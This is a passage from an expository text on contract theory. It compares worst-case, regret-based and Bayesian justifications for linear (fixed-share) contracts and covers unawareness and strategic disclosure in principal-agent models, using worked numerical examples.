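|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Free, yields just over 0.1 on average | 0.08 | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Free, yields just over 1.5 on average | 1.13 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Free, yields just over 2 on average | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Costs 2.7, always yields 8 | 3 | 2.4 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Free, always yields 8 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | 8 |

The 40% share earns more than the half share in four of the six rows. The max-min rule still ranks the half share first, because its lowest entry is 1 and the 40% share's is 0.9. A critic would say that the principal gives up 0.4 in the most ordinary case, where the agent has no extra action, to gain 0.1 in a contrived one.

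The rule also ignores the upside. Learning that the agent might be able to produce 8 for free wouldn't change the principal's ranking, however likely she thought it was.

Another objection is that the rule tests each contract against a different agent, but the principal will face only one. As we saw, she could earn at least 1.53 from any particular agent if she knew what he could do.

### What a guarantee is for

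Carroll's main reply is that nobody has to take the max-min rule literally. Critics often object that real people rarely plan for the worst case. In his survey, Carroll answers that real people also rarely assign a probability to every possibility and maximise an average. Both rules are simplified models of behaviour that lies somewhere in between. He treats the max-min rule mainly as a precise way to state that linear contracts secure a profit for a principal who knows very little.

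His 2015 article gives a looser explanation of why people use such contracts. Just as economists simplify their models, a manager may be unable to write down her own problem exactly, let alone solve it. She may then accept a contract that does reasonably well across a class of approximate models. Carroll compares this to Herbert Simon's "satisficing", or accepting an option that is good enough. Many contracts would satisfy her, so the explanation needs the theorem that linear contracts give the best guarantee of this kind to account for her choosing a linear one.

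This defence supports using a fixed share more strongly than it supports setting that share at exactly 50%. A manager who wants an adequate guarantee has no strong reason to prefer a guarantee of 1 to a guarantee of 0.9.

Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, defend worst-case analysis as a way to discover useful mechanisms. They study designers who don't know what information the participants have, and argue that focusing on the hardest environments tends to produce simple mechanisms that also work well in other environments. Carroll is more cautious about simplicity, noting that max-min problems can have complicated solutions and that lawyers often make contracts robust by listing every contingency they can think of.

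A max-min choice may also be weakly dominated, meaning that another mechanism never does worse and sometimes does better. Carroll cites Tilman Börgers, who observed in 2017 that this is true of some mechanisms with the highest guarantee. In the running example, no other single contract dominates the half share, because it would have to guarantee at least 1, and only the half share does.

The literal reading of the worst-case rule is harder to avoid when several people follow it. In an equilibrium, each player must be unsure about the environment but certain that the others share that uncertainty and respond in a particular way. Carroll finds this combination hard to believe. He adds that people who plan for the worst over several periods may later want to abandon their plans.

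Worst-case planning has been an ordinary assumption for longer outside Western economics than within it. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov 2026) describes how Yuri Germeier and his colleagues in Moscow studied the "maximum guaranteed result" from the early 1970s. A related Soviet school, founded by Vladimir Burkov, commonly described what a manager did not know about subordinates as a set of possibilities without probabilities.

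### Why actions have odds but technologies do not

Carroll's principal plans for the worst technology but uses the average profit from each action. If she planned for the worst output as well, no contract could guarantee her a profit, because honest work yields nothing a quarter of the time. All contracts that never pay more than output would tie at zero, and she would have no basis for choosing among them. If she assigned probabilities to technologies as well as outputs, she would have an ordinary prior.

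The line between the two also matches the evidence she is likely to have. A sales manager can count how often a visit to a customer leads to an order, and after a few hundred visits she would have a fair idea of the odds. She has no similar record for methods she has never seen a salesperson use. But this reasoning is weaker for the unknown actions themselves, because the model assumes that they also have definite odds, which the agent knows, although nobody may have tried them often enough to find out.

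Planning for the worst-case outcome probabilities for each known action is a different problem, but as we saw, a linear contract can be best there too.

### A share of what was possible

The earliest result of this kind used a different standard. Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, studied a landlord who pays a worker according to output, without knowing how productive the worker is or how much he dislikes work. They found that a 50-50 split was the best worst-case choice in a broad class of cases, even if the landlord could use payment rules with sudden jumps. They call their criterion "maximin (regret)", and Carroll explains that it measures the landlord's profit as a fraction of what was possible.

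In the simplest case, producing output a costs the worker ka²/2, and the landlord doesn't know k. No contract can guarantee a positive profit, because k may be so large that the worker can produce almost nothing. But a fraction can still have a guarantee. The output that creates most surplus is 1/k, and the surplus is then 1/(2k). With a share α, the worker produces α/k and the landlord keeps α(1 − α)/k, so the landlord's fraction of the possible surplus is

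2α(1 − α).

This does not depend on k, and it is largest at α = 1/2, where the landlord gets half.

Carroll describes the benchmark in two slightly different ways, as the total surplus and as what the landlord could have earned by knowing k. The two are equal here, because a landlord who knew k could keep the whole surplus by paying the worker exactly his cost for producing 1/k and nothing for any other output.

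To see why a nonlinear contract cannot do better, let U be the worker's payoff, and write u = kU and b = ka. Multiplied by k, the landlord's profit is b − b²/2 − u and the possible surplus is 1/2. If the landlord always gets at least a fraction r of the surplus, then

u ≤ b − b²/2 − r/2.

When k rises by a small percentage, u changes by that percentage of u − b²/2, which is at most b − b² − r/2. Since b − b² is at most 1/4, u would keep falling if r were above 1/2 and would eventually become negative. That is impossible because the worker can always do nothing. Carroll reports that the original proof also used a differential inequality, though without discussing the economics behind it.

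Sylvain Chassang's 2013 result, which Carroll also describes, covers another class of environments in which the possible surplus may be tiny. Chassang too uses the ratio of profit to surplus and finds that a linear contract is best. For each contract, he finds an environment where it does no better than the best linear contract's lower bound. Carroll instead turns a nonlinear contract into a better linear one.

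In the running example, honest work costs a quarter of what it produces and creates a surplus of 3, of which the half share guarantees the principal 1. If she knew only that the most valuable job costs at most a quarter of its output, the half share would still guarantee her a third of the surplus from that job, however large that surplus was.

The ratio helps a principal who doesn't know the scale of the work. It is less suitable if she needs a certain sum of money, because earning 1 out of a possible 2 gives the same ratio as earning 1,000 out of a possible 2,000.

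### Minimising regret

Regret is the difference between what a fully informed principal would have earned and what the principal earns. In the running example, if the agent has only the known actions, the half share gives her 2 instead of 3, so her regret is 1. If he also has a free action that always yields 8, her regret is 4, because she pays him 4 for output he would have produced for nothing.

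If the principal pays the agent half the output, her regret is never more than 4. Let U be the agent's payoff from the action he chooses. She keeps as much as she pays him, so she earns at least U. No action would give him more than U or her more than 4, so total surplus is at most U + 4. Even a fully informed principal could not earn more than that.

Every other fixed share has a larger maximum regret:

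- With a share of 60%, she pays 4.8 if the agent can produce 8 for free.
- With a share of 40%, the agent may have both a free action that yields just over 1.5 and one that always yields 8 and costs slightly more than 2.6. He takes the free action, so she earns 0.9. If she had known, she could have paid him just enough for the more productive action and kept almost 5.4, so her regret is about 4.5.

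Giving the agent a larger share of output is costly to the principal if he is better than she expected, but a smaller share may not motivate him to do valuable work. An even split balances these two mistakes.

The max-min rule gave the same number, but this is a coincidence. If honest work cost 2 instead of 1, a share of about 71% would give the highest guarantee, 0.34. The half share would still have a lower maximum regret, 4 compared with about 5.7, but it would guarantee nothing, because the agent would earn nothing from honest work after its cost. A principal who minimises regret might therefore give up her guarantee entirely.

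This choice depends largely on the possibility of high output, which the principal may find as far-fetched as critics of max-min find the worst technologies. If the agent could conceivably produce 800, most of the principal's possible regret comes from that case.

Choosing the share at random reduces the maximum regret here as well. If the principal draws shares up to about 63%, with the same kind of density as before, her average profit equals the agent's payoff at the top share. The possible surplus exceeds that payoff by at most 37% of 8, so her regret is at most 2.94. Carroll describes a similar result by Dirk Bergemann and Karl Schlag for a seller who knows only that a buyer's value for a good lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case the buyer values it at zero, so max-min cannot rank prices. A seller who minimises maximum regret randomises the price.

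There are still few results on regret in contracting, and none justifies linear contracts as generally as Carroll's theorem. One of them is Oesterheld and Conitzer's even split for experts, though their expert can owe money. *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (2024) studies a principal who is unsure what the agent's actions cost him and who can offer menus of randomised contracts.

Durandard and Ghersengorin (2024) apply the regret standard to a regulator. The regulator restricts the contracts that a firm may offer a worker with limited liability, but doesn't know what the worker can do or what production costs the firm. The regulation with the smallest worst-case regret is a minimum piece rate, a floor on what the worker earns for each unit produced. The firm may still choose a more complicated contract above that floor.

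### Assigning odds to the technologies

A principal with a prior can weigh every row of the first table by its probability. If she is fairly sure the agent has no extra action, she will prefer a low share. But she needs a prior over the details of actions, not only over how productive they are.

Suppose the principal believes that the agent has one free action besides honest work, which yields 0.4 on average. If she believes it yields 4 a tenth of the time, her best contract pays 4 for an output of 8 and nothing for an output of 4. If she believes it yields 8 a twentieth of the time, her best contract pays 2 for an output of 4 and nothing for an output of 8. Either contract earns her 3 if she is right. If she plans for one case and the other is true, the agent takes the free action and she earns 0.2. Paying the agent half the output earns her 2 in both cases.

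Economists have found conditions under which a principal with ordinary probabilities would also choose a linear contract. In the best-known model, by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1987), an agent works continuously and can adjust his effort as he watches output accumulate, though output also fluctuates at random. Both parties are risk averse, to a degree that does not depend on their wealth. The principal can make pay depend on the entire history of output.

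Since past gains and losses do not affect anyone's attitude to risk, the problem looks the same at every moment. The best incentive is therefore always the same too, and the agent's total pay is a fixed sum plus a fixed rate times total output. If the principal is risk neutral and effort a costs the agent ka²/2, that rate is

1/(1 + rkσ²),

where r measures his aversion to risk and σ² measures how random output is. The formula gives a risk-neutral agent the whole output, in return for a payment up front.

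Holmström and Milgrom presented the agent's many possible strategies as a reason for linearity, but Carroll thinks the main reason is the unchanging structure of the problem. Holmström and Milgrom also suspected that the argument for the robustness of linear rules "cannot be made effectively in any traditional Bayesian model". Carroll's paper is partly a response to that remark.

Peter Diamond's 1998 model is closer to Carroll's. The agent chooses between low and high effort, and high effort lets him produce any distribution of output with a certain average at the same cost. In the running example, the agent could spend 1 and choose any mixture of 0, 4 and 8 that averages 4. If the principal offered him 4 for an output of 8, he would choose an equal chance of 0 and 8 and collect 2 on average, twice his cost. A quarter share pays him 1 on average whichever distribution he chooses, so it leaves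 her 3.

Paying 1 for an output of either 4 or 8 would also leave the principal 3, so the quarter share is not the only best contract in this case. Carroll points out that Diamond's model generally has many best contracts, while uncertainty about which distributions are possible can make the linear contract the only best one. Diamond's principal also knows exactly what high effort costs, so she can offer as little as a quarter.

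In the 2020 model by Daniel Barron, George Georgiadis and Jeroen Swinkels, the agent can add fair gambles to his output at no cost. If he is risk neutral and has limited liability, the principal would like to concentrate pay on high outputs, as in the textbook model, but that would make him gamble. The closest she can get without rewarding gambles is to make pay linear in output.

In both of these models, linearity comes from the agent's freedom to reshape risk. The principal must know that he has this freedom, but she doesn't need to judge contracts by their worst case.

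### Trusting the model, but not entirely

A principal who believes her model is roughly right can start with the best contract under that model. To protect herself against small errors, she can also give the agent a small fraction of what that contract would leave her. Antić and Georgiadis apply the same correction to an existing contract, and *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* uses it in its proofs.

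The adjustment works because the agent now gains a little from anything that would have raised the principal's profit under the old contract. If the adjustment makes him change his action, the new action must have been more profitable for her under that contract than the old one.

The tuned contract in Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen's survey earned the principal 2.56 instead of 3.5 when she had one probability slightly wrong. If she also gives the agent 7% of what the contract leaves her, he goes back to the action she intended, and she earns about 3.26.

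Carroll reports general results showing that if the model is wrong by a small amount ε, the loss is at most of the order of √ε. Kristóf Madarász and Andrea Prat show this for sellers, and Carroll and Meng show it for hidden actions. These results offer little protection against an action the principal has left out of her model entirely, since that may be a large error.

### The price of simplicity

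Even a principal who trusts her model completely might prefer a fixed share because it is easy to explain. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues study how much this could cost her by comparing the best linear contract for a known technology with the best contract of any kind.

In one example, a free action yields 1 and another action yields 3 at a cost of 4/3. If the principal pays 4/3 only for an output of 3, she keeps 5/3. To get the same work with a fixed share, she would have to offer two thirds of output, which leaves her 1, the same amount she could earn by paying nothing.

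The loss can grow with the number of actions. Dütting and colleagues describe a family of cases, of which this is one with three actions:

| Output | Cost to the agent | Surplus | Smallest share that gets the agent to choose it | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |

Every fixed share leaves the principal at most 1. If each action always yields the output shown, she can instead pay 97.2 when output is 100 and nothing otherwise, which leaves her 2.8. With n actions and even larger gaps between them, the best contract earns almost n times as much as the best fixed share.

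No contract can earn more than n times as much as the best linear contract, where n is the number of actions. As the agent's share of output α rises, he moves to actions with higher output. At the share where he switches from one action to the next, he is indifferent between them, so the extra cost equals α times the extra output. The switch therefore adds 1 − α times the extra output to the surplus, which is no more than the principal's profit at that share. Each of the n actions thus adds at most the best linear profit to the total surplus, and no contract can earn more than the total surplus.

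The principal loses nothing in the running example because one of the two actions, doing nothing, creates no surplus. A quarter share earns the principal the whole surplus of 3.

Dütting and colleagues also prove bounds that don't depend on the number of actions. The worst possible ratio grows only with the logarithm of the range of average outputs, or with the logarithm of the range of costs. The loss can therefore be large only if the agent has many actions and both ranges are wide, and they think few standard models meet these conditions. Limiting the number of possible outputs does not bound the ratio, which can be arbitrarily large with just three.

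These bounds also hold when the benchmark is the total surplus. The loss remains even if the principal can use any contract under which pay never falls as output rises, because with n actions the best such contract may earn only 1/(n − 1) of the optimum.

Uncertainty about the agent's type can increase or reduce the loss from using a linear contract. With n actions and T types of agent whose probabilities the principal knows, *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) proves that the best linear contract earns at least on the order of 1/(n log T) of the total surplus, and in some cases no more than that order. But *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) shows that one fixed share is nearly optimal if the principal is sufficiently uncertain about the agent's type. The best contracts in the examples above exploit exact knowledge of costs, which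 the principal lacks when costs vary widely.

None of these bounds protects the principal against actions she doesn't know about. In the case with three actions, the contract that pays 97.2 for an output of 100 leaves the agent with nothing after his costs. If he also has a free gamble that yields 100 once in a thousand attempts, he takes it, and she earns about 0.003 on average, while paying nothing would guarantee her 1.

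| Criterion | What the principal must know | Recommended contract | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guarantee | The cost and average output of at least one productive action | A fixed share, √(c/E[y]) | Ignores how the contract does in every other case |
| Highest guaranteed fraction of the possible surplus | The form of the agent's costs, but not their scale | Half of output if costs are quadratic | Ignores how much money is at stake |
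| Smallest maximum regret | The highest output the agent might produce | Half of output in the running example; few general results | Depends heavily on the best technology she can imagine |
| Highest average profit under a prior | The odds of each technology and of each output | Depends on the prior; linear if the agent can freely reshape risk or the problem never changes over time | May fail badly if the prior is wrong in its details |
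| Best fixed share for a known technology | The cost and average output of every action | The share that earns most | May earn only 1/n of the optimum, and may guarantee nothing if there are unknown actions |

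## How does not imagining an action differ from being unsure about it?

The max-min rule cannot help a principal who believes she already knows everything the agent can do. In the running example, she would offer him the quarter share, which guarantees her nothing, without considering whether he had other options.

Economists distinguish three states of mind here:

- Under ambiguity, she can list the possibilities but cannot give them odds, like Ellsberg's gambler with the unknown urn.
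- Under awareness of unawareness, she knows that there are possibilities she has not thought of.
- Under plain unawareness, a possibility has never crossed her mind, and she does not suspect that anything is missing.

Auster (2012), in *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, describes plain unawareness as not knowing something, not knowing that one does not know it, and so on without end. Marie-Louise Vierø's work on contracting in vague environments instead concerns ambiguity, where the parties have only imprecise information about the odds.

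Carroll's principal seems to be in the middle state, because she suspects that the agent has options she cannot name. Formally, though, she faces ambiguity, because she can consider every output distribution and every cost without knowing what the agent would physically do.

### Modelling what nobody has thought of

The standard model of uncertainty starts from a list of states of the world. Someone who is unsure whether a firm will have to recall a product gives some probability to a recall and the rest to no recall. Someone who has never thought about recalls assigns neither probability, but the standard model still requires the two to add up to one. Eddie Dekel and colleagues proved in 1998 that the standard model cannot represent any nontrivial form of unawareness.

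In 2006, Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper proposed a model that has several lists of states, some more detailed than others. Auster gives a simple example in which two yes-or-no questions produce four states, but an agent who has thought of only one question sees two. If somebody mentions the other question, his list grows to four. Until then, he behaves as if its answer were fixed, without realising he has assumed anything.

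A model of awareness of unawareness has to let people refer to things they cannot describe. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2019) does this with a logic in which a person can be aware of a concept without being aware of the properties that define it, so she can reason about her own unawareness. *Object-based unawareness* (Board and Chung, 2022) also separates what a person is unaware of from what she simply does not know.

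Being unaware of an event can lead to different behaviour than believing it has probability zero. Filiz-Ozbay (2011), in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, gives the example of a homeowner who thinks only of a small damage, which she expects for certain, and would pay its full cost to insure against it. When an insurer offers to cover a large damage as well, she is willing to pay more. If she had already considered the large damage and given it probability zero, she would pay nothing extra to cover it.

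Auster is more cautious. Her results would also follow if the agent gave some outcomes zero probability and the principal could raise those probabilities by talking to him. But in the standard model, new information can only rule states out, so it never raises a probability from zero. The economist Evan Piermont goes further and argues that no model of uncertainty, however complex, can reproduce how unaware people choose.

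### Beliefs after a discovery

When a person learns that something did not happen, Bayes' rule removes that possibility and scales up the others in proportion. Edi Karni and Vierø proposed that a person who discovers a new possibility does the reverse, scaling down her old probabilities to make room for it while keeping their ratios the same. They call this reverse Bayesianism.

Suppose the principal discovers that honest work can also yield 16. If she gives the new output a probability of 10%, the probabilities of 0, 4 and 8 become 22.5%, 45% and 22.5%. The rule does not determine the 10%, so two people who follow it can disagree about that number.

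Filiz-Ozbay imposes the same condition on a customer who learns of a new risk from an insurance contract. The condition does not determine how much weight the customer gives the new risk, and the insurer may be able to exploit that.

In one of her examples, a customer owns a good worth 1,000. It will suffer damage of 100 with probability 99% or 900 with probability 1%, but she has thought only of the smaller damage. The insurer can cover just that damage for a premium of 100 and earn 1 on average. If he also mentions the larger one, she has to guess how likely it is. If she guesses 99%, she will pay up to about 896 for full cover that costs him 108 on average.

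The customer could ask why the insurer mentioned the large damage. By her estimate, he expects a profit of only about 4 from full cover, but he could have earned 99 by not mentioning it. Filiz-Ozbay therefore considers a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the customer must also see the contract as the insurer's best choice. This rules out the guess of 99%, but the protection is weak, because she could still guess 75% and would then pay 775.

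Carroll's principal needs no rule for revising probabilities when she learns of a new action, because she assigns no probabilities to technologies. She adds the action to the known technology. This can raise a contract's guarantee but never lower it.

### Whether to tell the other party

A party who knows more can choose what to reveal. Filiz-Ozbay proves that there is always an equilibrium in which a single insurer tells the customer nothing new, and that in some cases the insurer leaves something out in every equilibrium that meets the stricter condition. A policy covering damage from any cause would need no list of risks, but it would cost the insurer 108, and the customer in the example would pay at most 100 because she can't imagine a larger loss.

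Auster adds hidden effort. In her example, a firm's owner hires a manager. One of the firm's products may harm people's health, which could force a recall. The manager has never thought of this, although a recall is less likely if he works hard. He is risk averse, and his pay cannot fall below zero.

If the owner does not mention the possibility of a recall, she can pay him nothing after one. He does not take this into account, so he accepts a contract that pays him less on average than he expects. If she tells him, he will want compensation for the risk, but she can use a recall as evidence about his effort, which makes it cheaper to motivate him.

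The table uses the utility function and effort costs from one of Auster's illustrations. A manager who slacks causes a recall half the time, and the owner also sees another, weaker sign of his effort.

| Chance of a recall if he works hard | Average pay if she says nothing | Average pay if she tells him |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| 40% | 6.9 | 10.7 |

In the first row, a recall is five times as likely if the manager slacks, so the owner gains a lot by tying his pay to it. In the second row, a recall is common whatever he does, so she learns little about his effort from one and saves more by leaving him unaware of the possibility. Auster concludes that the principal should reveal events that are unlikely but informative about effort. If she could observe effort directly, she would never reveal anything.

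Auster shows that, under fairly mild conditions, the contract gives the manager no reason to be suspicious, because a profit-maximising owner would offer exactly that contract if the manager's picture of the world were complete. Chen and Zhao (2013), in *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, consider parties who may reject an offer because it seems too good to be true.

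Competition can encourage disclosure, but it doesn't always. With several insurers in Filiz-Ozbay's example, there is an equilibrium in which they all cover both damages for 108, and Auster finds that enough rival principals will make the agent fully aware. However, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson found in 2006 that firms may have no incentive to warn customers about hidden charges. Customers who know about the charges benefit from the others' ignorance, so a firm that warns a rival's customers gives them no reason to switch.

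An agent may also be unaware of his own options. In *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012), an agent who has never thought about how hard to work follows his habits. The principal can pay him a flat wage and let him continue, or she can tell him that he has a choice. If she tells him, she has to give him incentives, which expose him to risk that she must pay him to bear. She says nothing if his habits are close enough to what she wants.

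In one numerical example, an agent who knows about the choice would succeed 19% of the time under the best incentive contract. The principal prefers an unaware agent to this one if the unaware agent's habits bring success between 15% and 39% of the time. At the lower end of this range, the unaware agent produces less than he would with incentives, but the flat wage is cheaper.

The principal often cannot tell which workers are aware of their options. An aware worker will pretend not to be, take the flat wage and do as little as possible. Von Thadden and Zhao show that the principal keeps quiet if there are many unaware workers, and otherwise may tell everyone about their options. Each policy tends to preserve the conditions that made it profitable, but a firm may switch abruptly as more of its workers become aware.

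Carroll's guarantee has a similar requirement. Honest work can set a minimum for the agent's payoff only if he knows that he can do it. The recommended action that Carroll includes in the contract makes sure he knows, at no cost.

### A principal who suspects nothing

If the principal is the unaware party, the agent decides what she finds out. Francetich and Schipper (2020), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who has not thought of certain events that affect a supplier's costs. Only some types of supplier gain by telling her about these events before she offers a menu of contracts, so she also learns something about a supplier from his disclosure. Zhao, in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, finds that a less aware investor tends to let an expert choose among more projects, which gives the expert more reason to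 keep her unaware.

*Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) applies the idea to hidden actions. The agent first chooses a list of actions to disclose. The principal believes the list is complete and accurate, and offers the contract that would be best for her if it were. The agent then does what she expects, so she never discovers her mistake. Deng and Li intend this as a simplified model of long relationships in which the principal infers what the agent can do from how he behaves, as when the agent in the two-period example hid his easier method.

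How much the agent can gain depends on whether the principal can check his costs. If she cannot, he lists only idleness and honest work, and claims that the work costs as much as it produces, which is 4 in the running example. She concludes that she can earn nothing whether he works or not. Since she is assumed to settle such ties in his favour, she pays him the whole output. He does the work at its true cost of 1 and keeps the surplus of 3.

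If the principal can check costs, the agent has to bear any cost he discloses, but he can still inflate it by making the work harder than necessary. Deng and Li find his best strategy when she offers linear contracts, and their formulas give the last row of this table.

| What the principal sees | Share she offers | She earns | He gains | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 25% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
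| A false cost that she cannot check | 100% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Costs that he really bears | 72% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.79 |

In the last case, the work costs the agent 1.79 instead of 1. He also discloses a range of less productive actions, chosen so that the principal would earn 1.10 from any share up to 72%. Nature uses a technology of the same form against the best lottery, where the principal earns 1.53 at every share up to about 62%. She earns more against Nature because she knows the agent can do honest work at its true cost, which he hides here.

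Deng and Li prove that an agent who can only disclose costs he bears secures at least 1/e of the largest possible surplus, or about 37%. The principal never earns more than she would if she knew the truth, and in some cases she earns almost nothing.

The max-min rule would not protect the principal from false information about the known technology. Suppose the agent claims that honest work costs 3.9 and she cannot check. Carroll's formula then gives him about 99% of output and her a guarantee of less than 0.001, which still holds but is hardly worth having. The rule lets her plan for actions missing from her list, but she still has to be right about at least one productive action on it.

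### Thinking before signing

Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, studies people who know that they are unaware of some possibilities. A buyer and a seller can sign a contract for a familiar design. They know that another design may suit the buyer better, but they cannot yet describe it. Either can think harder before signing and may then discover it.

Suppose the familiar design has a 20% chance of being wrong, which would make it worth 5 less to the buyer. The seller can convert it to the right design afterwards at a cost of 1. If they split the net gain of 4 equally, the buyer pays the seller 3. Had the buyer thought of the right design beforehand, together they would have saved only the conversion cost of 1. The buyer would have saved 3 but lost the discount of up to 0.5 that the seller gives on the familiar design because he expects to profit from converting it.

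The buyer may therefore put more effort into thinking than is worthwhile for the two of them together. Tirole concludes that contracts can be too complete. If the buyer thinks of a better design, he also can't charge the seller for it, because describing it reveals that it is the right one.

With a robust contract, the principal accepts the lower profit of the half share instead of searching for the actions that would make the quarter share fail.

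### Do unforeseen events matter if payoffs are predictable?

In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that the parties to a contract may not need to describe events in advance. If they can assign probabilities to their future payoffs, then under certain conditions they can do as well as if they could describe every event.

Suppose a buyer and a seller know that one of many possible machines will be worth 10 to the buyer next year and cost the seller 4, while the others will be worthless. They cannot describe any of the machines yet, but they can agree now on a price of 7 for whichever one turns out to be valuable. Next year, each of them names that machine, and the contract sets penalties so that neither gains by lying.

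One reply is that the parties may not stick to the penalties. If their reports conflict, the contract has to impose an outcome that is bad for both of them, and they could then agree to renegotiate. In a 2008 article, Tirole accepts that renegotiation never helps the parties and can hurt them. He also cites papers by Ilya Segal and by Oliver Hart and John Moore in which, under some circumstances, even the best complete contract is a simple one.

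The article keeps the assumption that payoffs are predictable, but its parties still sign contracts that may need changing, because thinking takes effort. It assumes that the buyer learns whether the design suits him only after delivery, which rules out schemes that would get him to reveal beforehand how much he values it.

A more basic objection to the forecast came from Tirole himself, in a 1999 article that Filiz-Ozbay quotes. He raised the "serious issue" of how people assign probabilities to payoffs from events they cannot conceive of, and how they come to agree on those probabilities. In Filiz-Ozbay's own model, a customer who has never imagined a loss of 900 gives it no probability and leaves it out of her calculations, so Maskin and Tirole's argument does not apply to her.

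The argument is stronger for people who know they may have missed something. A buyer can often put a rough value on a machine that suits her needs before anyone has designed it.

In Carroll's model, the corresponding assumption is that the principal knows the possible outputs, the lowest of which is zero, and observes output correctly. She can ignore the agent's physical actions because she knows their possible results. This assumption is weaker than Maskin and Tirole's in one respect, because she does not need to assign probabilities to the technologies.

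The principal can benefit from an output she never imagined. Suppose the agent can produce 16, which she never imagined, at a cost of 6. If he receives half the output, he gains 2 after his cost, compared with 1 from honest work, so he produces 16 and she earns 8. A contract that paid only for outputs of 4 and 8 would give him no reason to produce 16.

Unimagined losses are more dangerous. Suppose a free action yields 8 with probability slightly above 1/4 and otherwise loses 8. The agent gets half of any gain and his pay cannot go below zero, so the action pays him slightly more than 1 on average and he prefers it to honest work. The contract was supposed to guarantee the principal 1, but she loses about 5 on average.

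## Does the guarantee survive unforeseen actions whose effects nobody measures?

The principal could see the loss of 8 in that example, but other bad effects never show up in output. A salesperson can meet a target by misleading customers, and a driver can deliver on time by skipping the safety checks. Carroll's theorem that a fixed share gives the best guarantee does not cover such effects, because it assumes that output y measures everything the principal cares about.

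An agent who enjoys a bad action may accept less pay for it, and a principal may lose money from unmeasured harm while the agent earns more. Either possibility weakens the guarantee.

Carroll covers actions that the agent enjoys. The figures below for theft, unmeasured harm and false reports apply his argument to the running example and do not come from a paper. In that example, honest work yields 4 on average at a cost of 1, and the half share guarantees the principal 1.

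### Actions the agent enjoys

Private benefits, such as free time or a favour to a friend, count as negative costs in the model. Suppose no action can be worth more than b to the agent in this way. Carroll shows that the principal can add b to the cost of every action and then solve the original problem, because adding the same amount everywhere does not change which action the agent prefers. Honest work now counts as costing 1 + b, so the best guarantee is

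(2 − √(1 + b))².

| Largest private benefit b | Half share guarantees | Best share | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 71% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0 | 87% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0 | none | 0 |

The principal has to offer a larger share because the agent may now have something he would rather do than honest work. At b = 1, a pastime that produces nothing could be worth 1 to him, as much as he gains from working for half of the output. At b = 3, the pastime could be worth as much as the whole surplus from honest work, and then no contract guarantees the principal anything.

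Theft can easily reach that limit. An agent who does the honest work and keeps all the output gains 4 at a cost of 1. For the principal, this is an action with zero output and a private benefit of 3, which is why Carroll excludes agents who could steal everything.

Theft does less damage if it is wasteful. Suppose the agent gets only 40% of the value of what he steals, perhaps because stolen goods sell at a discount. A half share of output is then enough to stop him stealing, so the principal's guarantee is still 1. If he gets 60%, she has to give him a 60% share to prevent theft, and her guarantee falls to 0.93. If he gets 75%, it falls to 0.67.

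### Harm that output does not show

Now suppose that an unknown action may do the principal up to H of unmeasured harm, while honest work does none. In the worst case under the half share, the agent takes the same free action as before, which yields just over 2 but now also does harm H, so the principal is left with about 1 − H.

No other way of paying for output fixes this. Under any contract that pays the agent something, some action is worst for the principal. Another action could have the same cost and the same chance of each output, but also cause harm H. The agent earns the same from both, so he is just as willing to take the harmful one. The guarantee of every such contract therefore falls by exactly H. The guarantee of the best lottery over shares likewise falls from 1.53 to 1.53 − H.

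Even a complete list of the possible output distributions would not protect the principal from unmeasured harm. Suppose the principal knows that the agent can only do nothing or produce the same output distribution as honest work. The agent can do the work carefully at a cost of 1, or carelessly at a cost of 0.9 while causing harm H. Any contract based on output pays the same on average for both, so the agent prefers careless work to careful work.

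When H is above 1, the principal can rule out a loss only by paying nothing. An agent with no pay at stake follows the principal's recommendation, which could be to stay idle, so the principal is guaranteed zero. She should therefore not offer any share.

Harm may instead grow with the scale of the activity, as complaints grow with sales. Suppose it is at most a fraction η of output. In the worst case each unit of output is worth only 1 − η to the principal, and Carroll's problem returns with smaller numbers. The best share is √(1 − η)/2, and it guarantees

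(2√(1 − η) − 1)²

as long as η is below 3/4. If harm can consume 36% of output, for instance, she should offer 40% and is guaranteed 0.36. The half share would guarantee 0.28.

So private benefits raise the best share and proportional harm lowers it. If b is 0.25 and η is 20%, the best share is again one half, but the guarantee is only 0.45.

### Output that the agent can fake

Suppose the agent can report an output of 8 when the true output is 0. Under the half share, the principal pays him 4 and receives nothing, so she loses 4. He prefers this to honest work whenever the deception costs him less than 3. If he can always fake any output for free, paying for reported output cannot motivate work, because he will report whichever output earns him the most.

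More often, faking takes some effort. Suppose each unit of exaggeration costs the agent γ. He reports honestly if his share α is at most γ. Above γ, he always reports 8, and his pay net of the cost of faking is 8(α − γ) + γy. An extra unit of true output still earns him only γ, so the principal gains nothing by raising the share above γ. With γ = 0.4, she should therefore offer 40%, which guarantees her 0.9. With γ = 0.3, the most she can guarantee with a fixed share is about 0.47.

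A bonus is easier to exploit than a half share of output. With a bonus of 8 for an output of 8, the agent earns 8 by exaggerating an output of 4 to 8, or 2 for each unit of exaggeration. The half share pays him 0.5 per unit.

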